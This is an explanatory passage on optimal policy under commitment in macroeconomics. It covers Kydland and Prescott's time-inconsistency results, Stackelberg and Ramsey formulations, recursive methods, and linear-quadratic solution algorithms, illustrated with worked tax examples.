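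In Nuño's model, agents start with the same preferences and opportunities but have different luck, so at any date some are richer than others. Each agent solves its own Bellman equation, taking the future paths of prices and policy as given. Their choices determine how the distribution of agents changes over time, and prices adjust until markets clear. Under commitment, the leader chooses a Ramsey plan, and each agent's actions depend on the whole plan. Nuño also solves the problem of a planner who can dictate every agent's actions. This problem is easier because the planner does not need the agents' Bellman equations as constraints.

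The leader needs these constraints for agents in every possible situation and at every date. Each constraint has a multiplier, which starts at zero and later measures what breaking an earlier promise would be worth to the leader. Nuño describes his proofs as informal. They establish conditions that any optimal plan must satisfy, but not that such a plan exists.

### Whether the public is a player

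A game theorist might object that none of this makes the public a player, because the public has no common aim and cannot decide anything as a body. Bassetto points out that competitive equilibrium, in which all households respond optimally to policy and to each other's choices, is not a strategic concept. Chari and Kehoe accept that the usual policy model is not a standard game. It does not record consumers' past actions, and it does not define what happens if identical people act differently or someone breaks a budget constraint.

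Chari and Kehoe responded by constructing a game that includes individual households. The government first chooses its whole sequence of tax rates, and then a continuum of households respond, each seeing only its own actions and aggregate outcomes. In a subgame perfect equilibrium of this game, households would respond optimally to every policy the government might have chosen, including those it rejects. The equilibrium policies and allocations are the same as those of the Ramsey plan.

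Requiring households to respond optimally to every policy, including those the government doesn't choose, prevents the public from making threats. Under the weaker concept of Nash equilibrium, households have to respond optimally only to the policy the government actually chooses. They could then all plan to stop saving and working unless the government picked a particular tax rate, and the government would pick it. Any competitive equilibrium could arise this way, including very bad ones. But no household would carry out the threat, since each would do better by saving and working as usual. Barthélemy and Mengus impose a similar requirement, because otherwise the private sector could in effect commit itself and stop the government from making certain promises.

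To solve its problem, the leader needs to know how people will respond to each policy. Their response can be predictable even if they have no common purpose, so the objection to calling the public a "player" is fair as a comment on the word but does not affect the solution.

Bassetto's more damaging objection is that the leader in such a game can announce a policy it could not carry out. If nobody saved in the two-period example, taxes of 10% on savings and work would raise 0.09, half of what the government needs. Chari and Kehoe deal with such cases by giving the government a huge penalty for missing its budget, while households still expect the announced rates to apply. Bassetto proposes that the government instead commit to a feasible response to each level of saving. In the example, it could fix the tax on savings at 10% and adjust the tax on work to cover any shortfall. If nobody saved,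 the tax on work would have to be 23.5%, but each household would still want to save 0.9, so an economy without saving could not be an equilibrium.

Such a rule is not always available. In one of Bassetto's examples, a tax on capital income is the only source of revenue, and people can enjoy their later consumption only if the government pays for something like a police force. If nobody saves, there is no revenue and no police, so nobody has a reason to save, whatever the government has promised. The Ramsey outcome is still an equilibrium, but the government cannot guarantee that households will reach it.

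## The 1980 solution: carrying last period's shadow price forward

A government that knows how the public will respond to every plan still has to find the best plan among infinitely many. In 1977 Kydland and Prescott concluded that control theory could not help with this, but in 1980 they published a modified form of control theory as a method for doing it.

### The missing term

In a footnote to the 1977 article, Kydland and Prescott say they had set out to show the opposite, that control methods do work when people have rational expectations. They noticed early on that the methods did not produce the best policy, but thought this a minor problem until the economist Christopher Sims criticised their first analyses.

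Their argument needs only two periods. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's policies, $d_1$ and $d_2$ the public's decisions, and $S$ the social objective. The first decision depends on both policies, because people look ahead, so $d_1 = D_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. The second is $d_2 = D_2(d_1,\pi_1,\pi_2)$. A government that waits until the second period and then does its best takes $d_1$ as given, and sets

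$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial d_2}\frac{\partial D_2}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

The best policy chosen in advance satisfies a longer condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial d_2}\frac{\partial D_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial D_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial d_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial d_2}\frac{\partial D_2}{\partial d_1}\right]=0.$$

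The extra term is the effect of the second policy on the first decision, multiplied by the value of a change in that decision. It is zero for a reservoir, but not in Kydland and Prescott's example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. Once houses stand there, the government will want to protect them with dams and levees, and people build there because they expect this protection. A government that chooses the best response to existing houses ignores the houses that its protection will attract.

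### Re-estimating and re-optimising

Real policy makers also have to estimate how the public behaves. Kydland and Prescott simulated an industry in which firms plan investments that become productive two periods later, fast expansion costs extra, and demand fluctuates. The government varies an investment tax credit, which reduces a firm's tax bill for each unit it invests. The government's loss function penalises price changes, use of the credit, and deviations of output and investment from their targets.

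At first the credit is zero. Econometricians estimate how firms invest, and the government uses control theory to calculate the best rule for the credit, wrongly assuming that firms will keep investing the same way. Firms understand the new rule and invest differently. The econometricians conclude that the structure of the economy has changed and estimate it again, the government calculates another rule, and so on.

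This process usually settled down, but whenever it did, Kydland and Prescott could find another linear feedback rule that performed better, usually much better. In one example, where shifts in demand tended to persist, the first two rounds improved performance, but it worsened after the third. The final rule was worse than leaving the credit at zero, by about as much as if the variables were on average 10% away from their targets. In another example, with different weights and with demand shifts that tended to reverse, the process never settled. Each new rule changed investment more than the last, and the fluctuations grew.

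The two-period tax example shows how an improvement can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose households expect the same tax on savings as last time, and the government treats the saving it observes as fixed.

| Round | Expected tax on savings | Saving | Actual tax on savings | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10% | 0.900 | 10% | 0.810 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.900 | 20% | 0.815 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.800 | 22.5% | 0.800 |
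| 3 | 22.5% | 0.775 | 23.2% | 0.795 |
| 4 | 23.2% | 0.768 | 23.4% | 0.793 |
| Limit | 23.5% | 0.765 | 23.5% | 0.792 |

Chatelain and Ralf object that the 1977 simulations have nothing to do with time inconsistency. They argue that the policy maker does badly because it keeps misestimating the economy, mistaking the effects of its own last rule for the way the economy behaves by itself. That seems right for the rounds before the process settles, and it may fully explain the example that never settled. It doesn't explain the poor result where the process did settle. In the last row of the table, the government's estimate of saving and the households' forecast of the tax are both correct, yet welfare is still lower than under the original plan because of the term the government leaves out.

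### Last period's marginal utility

The 1980 article keeps that term and still solves the problem one period at a time. Its economy has a representative household that works, consumes and owns capital, and a government that taxes income from labour and from capital. In a simplified version, the household maximises the sum of $\beta^t u(c_t,n_t)$, where $c_t$ is consumption and $n_t$ is work. It earns a wage $w_t$ and a return $r_t$ on its capital $k_t$. The government needs revenue of $g$ each period and cannot borrow. Let $\lambda_t$ be the household's marginal utility of consumption, which is also its shadow price of income. The household's best choices satisfy

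$$-u_n(c_t,n_t)=\lambda_t(1-\tau^n_t)\,w_t,\qquad \lambda_{t-1}=\beta\,\lambda_t\,[\,1+(1-\tau^k_t)\,r_t\,].$$

The first condition determines how much the household works, as in the static tax problem. The second is the Euler equation for saving. At date $t-1$ the household gave up a unit of consumption worth $\lambda_{t-1}$, and at date $t$ it gets the unit back with the after-tax return.

Households use the Euler equation to look ahead, but Kydland and Prescott used it to link the government's current choices to the household's past ones. By date $t$ the household has already consumed and saved based on what it expected, so $\lambda_{t-1}$ is fixed. A government that keeps to the plan must choose a tax and an allocation that make the household's earlier choice optimal.

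This is why they could treat $\lambda_{t-1}$ as something the government inherits, like the capital stock, and they called it a pseudo-state variable. The capital stock is there whatever the government wants, but a government could ignore $\lambda_{t-1}$ without violating any technical or budget constraint. It is part of the state only because the government has committed itself.

One number is enough because, as in Dockner and Neck's game, later policy affects today's decision only through a shadow price, here $\lambda_t$. The government can therefore choose $\lambda_t$ now and carry it into the next period, where the same equation links it to $\lambda_{t+1}$.

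### Which promises are possible

Only some values of $\lambda_{t-1}$ are possible. A household with a lot of capital may have saved because it expected a high after-tax return, but the return that any future policy could provide is limited. Before looking for the best plan, the government has to know which pairs of capital and inherited shadow price are consistent with some sequence of taxes.

Kydland and Prescott found this set by starting with a box large enough to contain every possible pair. They removed each pair from which no permissible policy today leads to another pair in the box tomorrow. They then repeated the test on the remaining pairs, since some may have led only to pairs that had been removed. The process converges to the greatest fixed point, the largest set in which every pair has a successor that is also in the set.

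The small firm that faced a path of tax rates provides a case that one can work out by hand. Its shadow price $\lambda$ equals its investment, so $k' = k+\lambda$, where the prime marks next period's value, and its Euler equation is

$$\lambda_{-1}=(1-\tau)-k+\lambda.$$

Suppose the tax rate must lie between 0 and 100%, and start with a box in which $k$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\lambda_{-1}$ between −10 and 10. Next period's capital must also lie between 0 and 1, so $\lambda$ cannot be below $-k$ or above $1-k$. Putting these limits and the limits on the tax into the Euler equation leaves only the pairs with

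$$-2k\le\lambda_{-1}\le 2(1-k).$$

In the second round, the next pair must satisfy this tighter condition as well, and the 2 on each side becomes 1.667. Further rounds give 1.625 and 1.619, and the limit is 1.618. The reservoir's Riccati equation gives the same number because both calculations repeatedly replace $a$ with $1+a/(1+a)$. A firm with capital of 0.9 can therefore have any $\lambda_{-1}$ from −1.456 to 0.162. At the upper end, the tax must be zero now and in every later period. A plan with $\lambda_{-1}=0.3$ would need a subsidy at some date, so the government could not have led the firm to expect it.

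### The functional equation

Call the set of possible pairs $\Omega$, and let $v(k,\lambda_{-1})$ be the highest welfare from now on when the economy starts with capital $k$ and the government must justify $\lambda_{-1}$. Then

$$v(k,\lambda_{-1})=\max\{\,u(c,n)+\beta\,v(k',\lambda)\,\}.$$

The government maximises over consumption, work, the two taxes and next period's capital, subject to four requirements:

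- output and existing capital cover consumption, public spending and next period's capital;
- tax revenue equals $g$;
- the household's two conditions hold, with $\lambda = u_c(c,n)$ in both of them;
- the new pair $(k',\lambda)$ belongs to $\Omega$.

This Bellman equation is like the reservoir operator's, but it has one more state variable and a set that the economist must calculate first. In the abstract of the 1979 version, Kydland and Prescott identify the set as the new feature, since "the constraint set as well as the value function are determined recursively".

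At date 0 the government has made no earlier promise, and it need not fulfil the expectations on which households based their past saving. It therefore chooses $\lambda_0$ freely, which is equivalent to choosing the $\lambda_{-1}$ that maximizes $v(k_0,\lambda_{-1})$. From date 1 onwards it must respect the value it chose. QuantEcon splits its Stackelberg problem in the same way. A "continuation" leader at each date takes the follower's forward-looking variable as given, and a leader at date 0 picks that variable's starting value.

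The two-period tax example shows what the extra state variable does. In that example, the marginal cost of saving is $k$, which serves as $\lambda_{-1}$, and households save until this cost equals the after-tax return $1-\tau_k$. Suppose households have saved 0.9. The following table gives total welfare for different values of the inherited promise.

| Inherited $\lambda_{-1}$ | Tax on savings | Tax on work | Welfare |
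|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 16.1% | 0.802 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 10% | 0.810 |
| 0.85 | 15% | 4.7% | 0.814 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0 | 0.815 |
| 0.75 | 25% | −4.3% | 0.814 |

Households that save 0.9 have $\lambda_{-1}=0.9$, so a government that carries this value into the second period taxes savings at 10%, as planned. It solves an ordinary optimisation problem there and has no reason to depart from the plan. A government that treated the second period as a new date 0 would pick the best row in the table and tax savings at 20%. The first government could not use that row, because households would have saved less than 0.9 if it had promised them 0.8.

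### Promises that depend on events

The article also extends the method to an economy with random shocks. The household then compares $\lambda_{t-1}$ with the expected value of next period's marginal utility multiplied by the after-tax return. This condition restricts only the expected value, so the government can promise different returns for different shocks.

This freedom can be valuable. Suppose that in the two-period example the government will need either 0.09 or 0.27 per household, with equal probability, and learns which amount it needs only after people have saved. If it taxes savings at 10% in both cases, the tax on work must be zero in the first case and 23.5% in the second, and expected welfare is 0.801. It does better to tax savings at zero when it needs 0.09 and at 20% when it needs 0.27. The expected tax on savings is still 10%, so households still save 0.9, and the tax on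 work can be 10% in both cases. Expected welfare is then 0.810, as high as if the government's needs were certain.

A household that has just paid the 20% rate might think the government has broken its promise. The rate is part of the plan only if the government also charges nothing when its needs are low, so an outsider who saw a single year could not tell whether the government was following the plan or breaking it.

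### What the solution was for

Kydland and Prescott did not expect a government to keep to the plan, so they proposed it as a benchmark against which to compare the time-consistent outcomes of different institutions. In the two-period example, welfare is 0.810 under the best plan and 0.792 under a government that chooses late. If a constitution capped the tax on savings at 15%, the late government would tax at the cap, households would save 0.85 and welfare would be 0.807. Comparing these figures with the benchmark shows that the cap recovers more than four fifths of the welfare lost through lack of commitment.

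They also thought the plan would be very hard to compute. An economist has to find the set $\Omega$ and then a function of two variables defined on it, and each extra asset or kind of household would add state variables. In *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations*, a chapter on whether fiscal policy can stabilise the economy, Kydland and Prescott (1980) looked for good rules instead of the optimal policy. They thought that the optimal policy would be too complicated, that economists lacked the estimates needed to calculate it, and that it would be time inconsistent anyway.

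They also remark that discounting is not central to the problem. In the two-period example, the government values the future as much as the present, but it still wants to change the tax after people have saved.

In 1977 Kydland and Prescott recommended constant tax rates and constant money supply growth as the safer course until economists understood fluctuations better. In their 1980 article they were less opposed to active policy and accepted that a feedback rule, under which taxes respond to the state of the economy, may do better than constant taxes.

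### Who called it a Stackelberg game

The 1980 article does not appear to use the word "Stackelberg" or the phrase "Ramsey policy". In 1977 Kydland and Prescott had used another name for the Stackelberg leader, calling the policy maker the "dominant" player, following Kydland's 1975 work on games with a dominant firm. That work cited the engineers Simaan and Cruz, who had used Stackelberg's name for such games in 1973.

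Chatelain and Ralf say that the 1980 article renamed the Stackelberg game "Ramsey optimal policy". The passage they quote supports a weaker claim, since it only mentions Ramsey's 1927 article as a forerunner that considered the dynamic problem briefly and "essentially assumes the dynamics away".

Economists seem to have adopted the labels "Ramsey" and "Stackelberg" later and gradually. By 1990 Chari and Kehoe were using Ramsey's name for the outcome under commitment. Lars Ljungqvist and Thomas Sargent's textbook presents the linear quadratic version as a dynamic Stackelberg problem, and QuantEcon uses "leader" and "follower" throughout its lecture on the two firms. Neither label changes the mathematics, though "Ramsey" usually implies that the leader is a government choosing among competitive equilibria.

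### Did control theory fail?

According to the abstract of the 1977 article, there is "no way" to make control theory applicable to economic planning when expectations are rational. Ljungqvist and Sargent attribute similar pessimism to another article that Prescott published that year, and they write that later work, including the 1980 article, has overturned it.

Chatelain and Ralf go further and say the 1977 claim was an overstatement even when it was made. In their view, the engineers had already solved the leader's problem in 1973 by extending the ordinary regulator, and the work that Ljungqvist and Sargent call more recent presents the same solution. That solution requires only that the government keep to its plan, an assumption the economist Guillermo Calvo had already proposed in 1978. They also quote David Kendrick's recollection of a 1975 conference at which Kydland spoke. A control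 engineer standing next to Kendrick was untroubled and said one just had to treat the matter as a problem in game theory.

Chatelain and Ralf think the overstatement did harm because it helped persuade leading academic economists that active stabilisation was pointless, and so delayed by a decade or more the use of newer control methods that allow for uncertainty about the economy. They also suggest that a preference for fixed rules shaped which engineering tools economists chose to import. These claims about motives and influence are harder to establish than the point about mathematics. Economists also had other reasons to turn away from the large models of the 1960s, including the models' poor forecasts in the 1970s.

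In the conclusion of the 1980 article, Kydland and Prescott say that they had rejected only the naive use of control theory. This fits the opening of the 1977 article, which describes control theory as choosing the best decision at each date given the current situation. It does not fit the "no way" in that article's abstract, or a later passage where they deny that the theory can be rescued by accounting for how a change of rule alters people's behaviour. In 1980 they did more or less that, using the extra state variable.

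Chatelain and Ralf have the stronger mathematical argument. Optimising from the physical state alone does give the wrong policy, as the 1977 article said, but the article was wrong to suggest that no version of control theory could give the right one. The 1980 method doesn't remove each new government's incentive to choose $\lambda$ afresh.

The Nobel Prize (2004) committee, in its background paper on the award to Kydland and Prescott, concentrates on this second problem. It says that economists cannot analyse optimal policy "solely by means of control theory" and should study it as a game between current and future policy makers, in which each government has to anticipate what the next will do. This is compatible with the Stackelberg game, since that game yields the plan a government would choose if its successors were bound by it, while the committee's game describes what happens if they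 are not.

### Carrying a promise or its price

Later economists turned the 1980 idea into practical methods. In 1998, Roberto Chang applied it to Calvo's 1978 model, in which the government controls the growth of the money supply. Households benefit when the money they hold gains value, but the government can raise its value only by collecting taxes and withdrawing money from circulation, and the taxes reduce output. How much money households hold today depends on all future policy, but only through one number, the marginal utility of next period's money balances.

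Chang used that number as the state variable. He found the set of its possible values by shrinking a large initial set, much as Kydland and Prescott had done, and then solved a Bellman equation on it. The recursion works because, as he proved, a competitive equilibrium without its first few periods is still a competitive equilibrium. The best equilibrium without its first few periods is usually no longer the best, because a Ramsey plan is usually time inconsistent.

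In 2001, Christopher Phelan and Ennio Stacchetti returned to a tax model with capital, but assumed that the government could change its mind instead of being committed to a policy. Their method still carries forward the household's marginal value of capital, but it also tracks the welfare that the government can expect if it does as people anticipate. By calculating all possible combinations of the two, they could find every outcome that a government without commitment might sustain.

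In *Recursive contracts*, published in 2019 after circulating for more than twenty years, Albert Marcet and Ramon Marimon carry forward the leader's multipliers on past promises instead of the promise itself. These multipliers measure how much the leader would gain by breaking those promises. Their sum starts at zero, since the leader has promised nothing at date 0, and changes as new promises become binding.

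In the two-period example, once households have saved 0.9, the multiplier on the promised return is 0.1125. Near the planned tax, this is how much welfare would rise per unit cut in the after-tax return on savings. Suppose the second-period government maximizes welfare plus 0.1125 times the after-tax return. The added term represents the past commitment as a weight on savers' interests. This modified objective is 0.905 at a tax of 20%, 0.910 at 15%, 0.911 at 10% and 0.909 at 5%, so the government chooses 10% without knowing what its predecessor promised.

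The main advantage is that the economist no longer needs to find the set $\Omega$. When promises take the form of minimum returns or minimum payments, any non-negative weight is admissible, whereas which promises are possible depends on everything the government might do later. This made the method popular for problems with several constraints, such as insurance arrangements that each member must prefer to leaving.

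The method can also produce wrong policies even when it finds the correct value of the best plan. Matthias Messner and Nicola Pavoni gave an example in 2004 in which it produces policies that are not optimal, and some that break the constraints. This happens when several actions are equally good at the given weights. The weights alone do not determine which of these actions keeps the earlier promise, so the economist has to check that the chosen one does. The problem does not arise in the tax example, because only one tax rate is best at a weight of 0.1125.

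## Solving the leader's problem with linear equations and quadratic losses

When the follower's equations are linear, the leader's loss is quadratic and the variables have no upper or lower limits, the leader can use the same Riccati equation as the reservoir operator, with one extra step at date 0. In a general model, an economist would have to find the set of promises a government could keep, or check that a weight on past promises selects the right action. Neither is necessary here.

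### Stacking the equations

The follower is the small firm that faced a path of tax rates. Suppose a storm has destroyed a tenth of its capital. Let $z_t$ be the percentage gap between its capital and the level it would hold untaxed, so $z_0=-10$. Let $x_t$ be its investment and $u_t$ the tax rate, in percentage points, that the government sets for date $t+1$. A negative rate is a subsidy. The past determines $z_t$, while $x_t$ can jump because it depends on future taxes.

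Investment adds to capital, so $z_{t+1}=z_t+x_t$. In this notation the firm's Euler equation is

$$x_t=-z_{t+1}-u_t+x_{t+1}.$$

Moving everything dated $t+1$ except the tax to the left gives the system

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}z_{t+1}\\x_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}z_t\\x_t\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}u_t,$$

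and multiplying by the inverse of the matrix on the left turns it into

$$y_{t+1}=Ay_t+Bu_t,\qquad y_t=\begin{pmatrix}z_t\\x_t\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

QuantEcon sets up the general problem in the same way, with any number of variables in $z$, $x$ and $u$. The rows for $z$ are laws of motion, and the rows for $x$ are the follower's Euler equations.

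The second row, $x_{t+1}=z_t+2x_t+u_t$, is only the firm's optimality condition rearranged, although it looks as if it carried investment forward from the past. Many paths satisfy this condition, and the firm's best response is the path that does not explode.

The government wants the capital rebuilt quickly and dislikes both taxes and subsidies, so it minimises the sum of $z_t^2+u_t^2$, without discounting. How it pays for a subsidy doesn't matter here. Its aims differ from the firm's because it ignores the firm's adjustment cost. In general, the leader minimises the sum of $\beta^t(y_t^\top Ry_t+u_t^\top Qu_t)$.

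### Two subproblems

In subproblem 1, the leader treats $x_0$ as given. It then has an ordinary regulator problem in which $y$ is the state. The regulator's formulas give $P$ and $F$ (with $A$ and $B$ multiplied by $\sqrt\beta$ if there is discounting), and the leader sets $u_t=-Fy_t$. The smallest loss it can achieve from $y_0$ is $y_0^\top Py_0$. For the firm and the government,

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}4.635&5.120\\5.120&7.488\end{pmatrix},\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}1.485&2.368\end{pmatrix}.$$

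In subproblem 2, the leader chooses $x_0$. Split $P$ into blocks that match $z$ and $x$. The loss is then

$$z_0^\top P_{11}z_0+2x_0^\top P_{21}z_0+x_0^\top P_{22}x_0,$$

which is smallest at

$$x_0=-P_{22}^{-1}P_{21}z_0.$$

In the example, $x_0$ is $-0.684z_0$, so investment starts at 6.84. Without intervention, the firm would invest 6.18. The government announces subsidies of 1.34%, 0.84% and 0.38% for dates 1, 2 and 3, and so on for later dates, and the firm chooses to invest 6.84 in response. The loss is 113.4, compared with 117.1 if the government did nothing.

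The condition for $x_0$ has another reading. In a regulator problem, the shadow prices of the state are $\mu_t=Py_t$, so the multiplier on $x$ at date 0 is

$$\mu_{x,0}=P_{21}z_0+P_{22}x_0.$$

Choosing the best $x_0$ is therefore the same as setting $\mu_{x,0}$ to zero. Up to a factor of 2, this multiplier measures how much the loss would rise if the leader had to start with slightly more investment. If it were not zero, the leader could lower its loss by announcing taxes that led to a different $x_0$. The table gives the outcome of subproblem 1 for four starting values.

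| $x_0$ | $\mu_{x,0}$ | Tax at date 1 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | −13.8 | 3.0% | 138.7 |
| 6.18 | −4.9 | 0.2% | 116.6 |
| 6.84 | 0 | −1.3% | 113.4 |
| 8.00 | 8.7 | −4.1% | 123.5 |

### One regulator, two starting conditions

Any row of that table could also describe a game against nature. Suppose an engineer steers a machine with position $z$ and speed $x$, under the same equations and loss. The engineer would find the same $P$ and $F$, because neither depends on where the system starts. But the machine's initial speed is given, not chosen by the engineer. If it is 5, the first row applies, and the multiplier on speed jumps to −13.8.

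| | Game against nature | Stackelberg game |
|---|---|---|
| Riccati equation, $P$ and $F$ | same | same |
| $z_0$ | inherited | inherited |
| Multiplier on $z$ at date 0 | jumps | jumps |
| $x_0$ | inherited | jumps to $-P_{22}^{-1}P_{21}z_0$ |
| Multiplier on $x$ at date 0 | jumps | zero |

Counting the starting values leads to the same conclusion. Each of the two variables in $y$ has a multiplier, so the example has four starting values. In both games, the terminal condition determines two of them and $z_0$ is inherited. The fourth restriction is an inherited $x_0$ in one game and $\mu_{x,0}=0$ in the other. In *A Simple Algorithm for Solving Ramsey Optimal Policy with Exogenous Forcing Variables*, Chatelain and Ralf quote a textbook by the engineers Bryson and Ho, who write that "We have simply traded one boundary condition" for another. Engineers call the zero multiplier a natural boundary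 condition. Dockner and Neck impose it in continuous time, where the leader's multiplier on the follower's shadow price must start at zero.

The same two steps solve QuantEcon's two-firm game, with the constant 1 added to $z$ to allow for linear terms in profit. Both firms start with an output of 1. The formula for $x_0$ gives a first-period expansion of 0.077 for the follower, while the leader expands by 0.110. If neither firm led and each responded only to current outputs, both would expand by 0.101. Leading raises a firm's discounted profit from 133.3 to 150.0, and following lowers it to 112.7, so together the firms earn about 4 less than they would without a leader.

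### Why the plan depends on history

After date 0, the multiplier on $x$ does not stay at zero.

| Date | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gap $z_t$ | −10 | −3.16 | −0.82 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Investment $x_t$ | 6.84 | 2.34 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Next period's tax $u_t$ | −1.34 | −0.84 | −0.38 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Multiplier $\mu_{x,t}$ | 0 | 1.34 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

At date 1 the multiplier is positive, so the government would gain if the firm invested a little less than under the plan. The government promised the date 2 subsidy partly to raise investment at date 0, and by date 1 that investment has already happened.

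Since $\mu_{x,t}=P_{21}z_t+P_{22}x_t$, the leader can replace $x_t$ in its rule with the multiplier:

$$u_t=-(F_z-F_xP_{22}^{-1}P_{21})\,z_t-F_xP_{22}^{-1}\mu_{x,t},$$

where $F_z$ and $F_x$ are the parts of $F$ that multiply $z$ and $x$. In the example this becomes

$$u_t=0.134\,z_t-0.316\,\mu_{x,t},\qquad \mu_{x,t+1}=-0.134\,z_t+0.316\,\mu_{x,t}.$$

The multiplier starts at zero, and everything that later enters it comes from past values of $z$. Substituting backwards gives

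$$u_t=0.134\,z_t+0.042\,z_{t-1}+0.013\,z_{t-2}+\dots,$$

with each weight 0.316 times the one before, back to date 0.

Two governments facing the same economy may set different taxes. With a capital gap of −3.16, a government at date 0 would set a subsidy of 0.42% for the next period, while one that has reached the same gap one period into the plan sets 0.84%. Half of the larger subsidy responds to the current gap, and the other half fulfils a promise made when the gap was −10.

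QuantEcon derives the general version differently. Under the plan, $y_{t+1}=(A-BF)y_t$, so $x_t$ is a weighted sum of last period's $z$ and $x$. Repeated substitution removes every $x$ back to date 0. The weights on past $z$ look different from those in the multiplier version, but the path is the same. Unless $F_x$ is zero, the leader's choice at any date after 0 depends on both current and past values of $z$.

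In the example there is a simpler form still. The multiplier equals minus last period's choice of tax, so the rule is

$$u_t=0.134\,z_t+0.316\,u_{t-1},$$

with $u_{-1}=0$. A government following this rule needs to know only the current gap and the last rate it set.

The choice between these versions matters when the government announces its rule. If it announces $u_t=-1.485z_t-2.368x_t$ and lets the tax respond to whatever firms invest, both roots of the resulting system are stable (each has a size of 0.34), but only one variable is predetermined. By Blanchard and Kahn's count, there are then infinitely many solutions, and nothing in the announcement leads firms to begin with 6.84. If it announces the version with the lagged tax, there are two predetermined variables, two stable roots and an unstable root of 2.68, so the plan is the only solution.

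A large follower in the two-firm game could influence the leader's output if the leader tied it to what the follower actually produced. QuantEcon therefore writes the leader's rule in terms of the output the plan predicts for the follower, and checks that the follower has no reason to depart from this prediction. In the solution, the follower makes the predicted change in output plus 10.3% of any gap between predicted and actual output. The gap is zero from the start, so the follower produces what the plan predicts. The follower's plan is also time consistent because, given the leader's output path, the follower solves an ordinary control problem and would choose the same continuation at any later date.

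### Adding shocks

Most macroeconomic models include shocks that fade gradually and that no policy can influence. Let $s_t$ be a vector of them, with

$$y_{t+1}=Ay_t+A_ss_t+Bu_t,\qquad s_{t+1}=\Phi s_t,$$

plus new random disturbances that certainty equivalence allows the leader to ignore when it calculates its rule. The shadow prices become $\mu_t=Py_t+P_ss_t$. The matrix $P$ is the same as before, and *A Simple Algorithm for Solving Ramsey Optimal Policy with Exogenous Forcing Variables* finds $P_s$ from

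$$P_s=\beta\,(A-BF)^\top(PA_s+P_s\Phi).$$

This is a Sylvester equation, in which the unknown matrix appears only to the first power, so it is easier to solve than the Riccati equation. (The article also allows the loss to include products of $y$ and $s$, which would add a term.) The leader's rule and the starting value are then

$$u_t=-Fy_t-F_ss_t,\qquad F_s=\beta\,(Q+\beta B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top(PA_s+P_s\Phi),$$

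$$x_0=-P_{22}^{-1}(P_{21}z_0+P_{s,x}s_0),$$

where $P_{s,x}$ contains the rows of $P_s$ that belong to $x$. (Some of the article's formulas for $x_0$ and for the response to shocks lack minus signs, although its proof has the right sign for $x_0$.)

Suppose the firm's capital is at its normal level when a boom raises the capital it wants to hold by 10 percentage points, and that this effect halves each period. The government still wants capital at its normal level. Without a tax, the firm would invest 2.36 at date 0. Solving the Sylvester equation, which here is two linear equations in two unknowns, gives an investment of 1.80. The government achieves this by announcing taxes of 0.94%, 1.01%, 0.73% and 0.45% for dates 1 to 4. The tax is largest at date 2, even though the boom is then half as strong as at date 1, because a tax at date 2 also discourages investment at date 0.

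If the same boom arrives unexpectedly at date 5 of an existing plan, the government can respond to it but cannot restart the plan. It keeps the multiplier on $x$ at the value already planned for that date, and investment jumps to 1.80 above the level it would otherwise have had. In general, $x$ responds to an unexpected change $\varepsilon$ in the shocks by $-P_{22}^{-1}P_{s,x}\varepsilon$, the same amount as at date 0.

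Chatelain and Ralf say that Ljungqvist and Sargent's general algorithm lacks the Sylvester step. An economist could also include the shocks in $z$ and solve a larger Riccati equation, which gives the same policy. The separate Sylvester step keeps the Riccati equation, the harder of the two, small. This saves time when estimating a large model requires solving it repeatedly.

They also point out that the leader does not need to calculate the multipliers at every date, although most algorithms had done so since the 1980s. Once the leader has $F$, $F_s$ and the starting value, it can simulate the whole plan and add up the loss.

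The last step deals with shocks that nobody observes directly. An economist who knows the government's rule can solve it for the shock. In the example, $s_t=(u_t+1.485z_t+2.368x_t)/0.521$, so last period's tax, capital gap and investment determine last period's shock. Substituting this into the rule gives an equation that econometricians can estimate, in terms of past observable variables and the newest disturbance. In general, $F_s$ must be invertible, so there must be as many shocks as instruments.

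Chatelain and Ralf say that policy makers could also implement this form of the rule. That claim seems too strong, because the rule still includes the current shock. A government that looked only at past variables would miss each shock in the period when it arrived.

### Conditions

Besides linear equations and a quadratic loss, the method requires instruments that can move every variable in $y$, directly or through other variables. Control engineers check this by testing whether the matrix $(B,\,AB,\,A^2B,\dots)$ has full rank. In the example, the tax does not appear in the equation for capital, but it affects investment, which affects capital a period later, so the condition holds.

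Shocks cannot meet this condition, so their own roots must be smaller than $1/\sqrt\beta$ in absolute value, the limit for a finite discounted loss. With $\beta=0.99$, a variable could grow by almost 0.5% per period forever and stay within this limit, although its root would be classified as unstable in Blanchard and Kahn's count, which puts the dividing line at 1.

The leader's loss must also include at least a small penalty on using its instruments, so that $Q$ is positive. $P_{22}$ must be positive too. Otherwise the formula for $x_0$ may give one of many equally good starting values, or even the worst one. When the loss is a sum of squares, $P_{22}$ cannot be negative. In the two-firm game the loss is minus the leader's profit, which is not a sum of squares, so the economist has to check the sign of $P_{22}$, which is about 25,556.

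Finally, the algebra puts no limit on the tax rate, so the solution can include rates above 100%. Economists usually apply the method to small deviations from a steady state, where such a limit would not matter. After a large shock, the solution may be a policy that no government could carry out.

### From control engineering to economics

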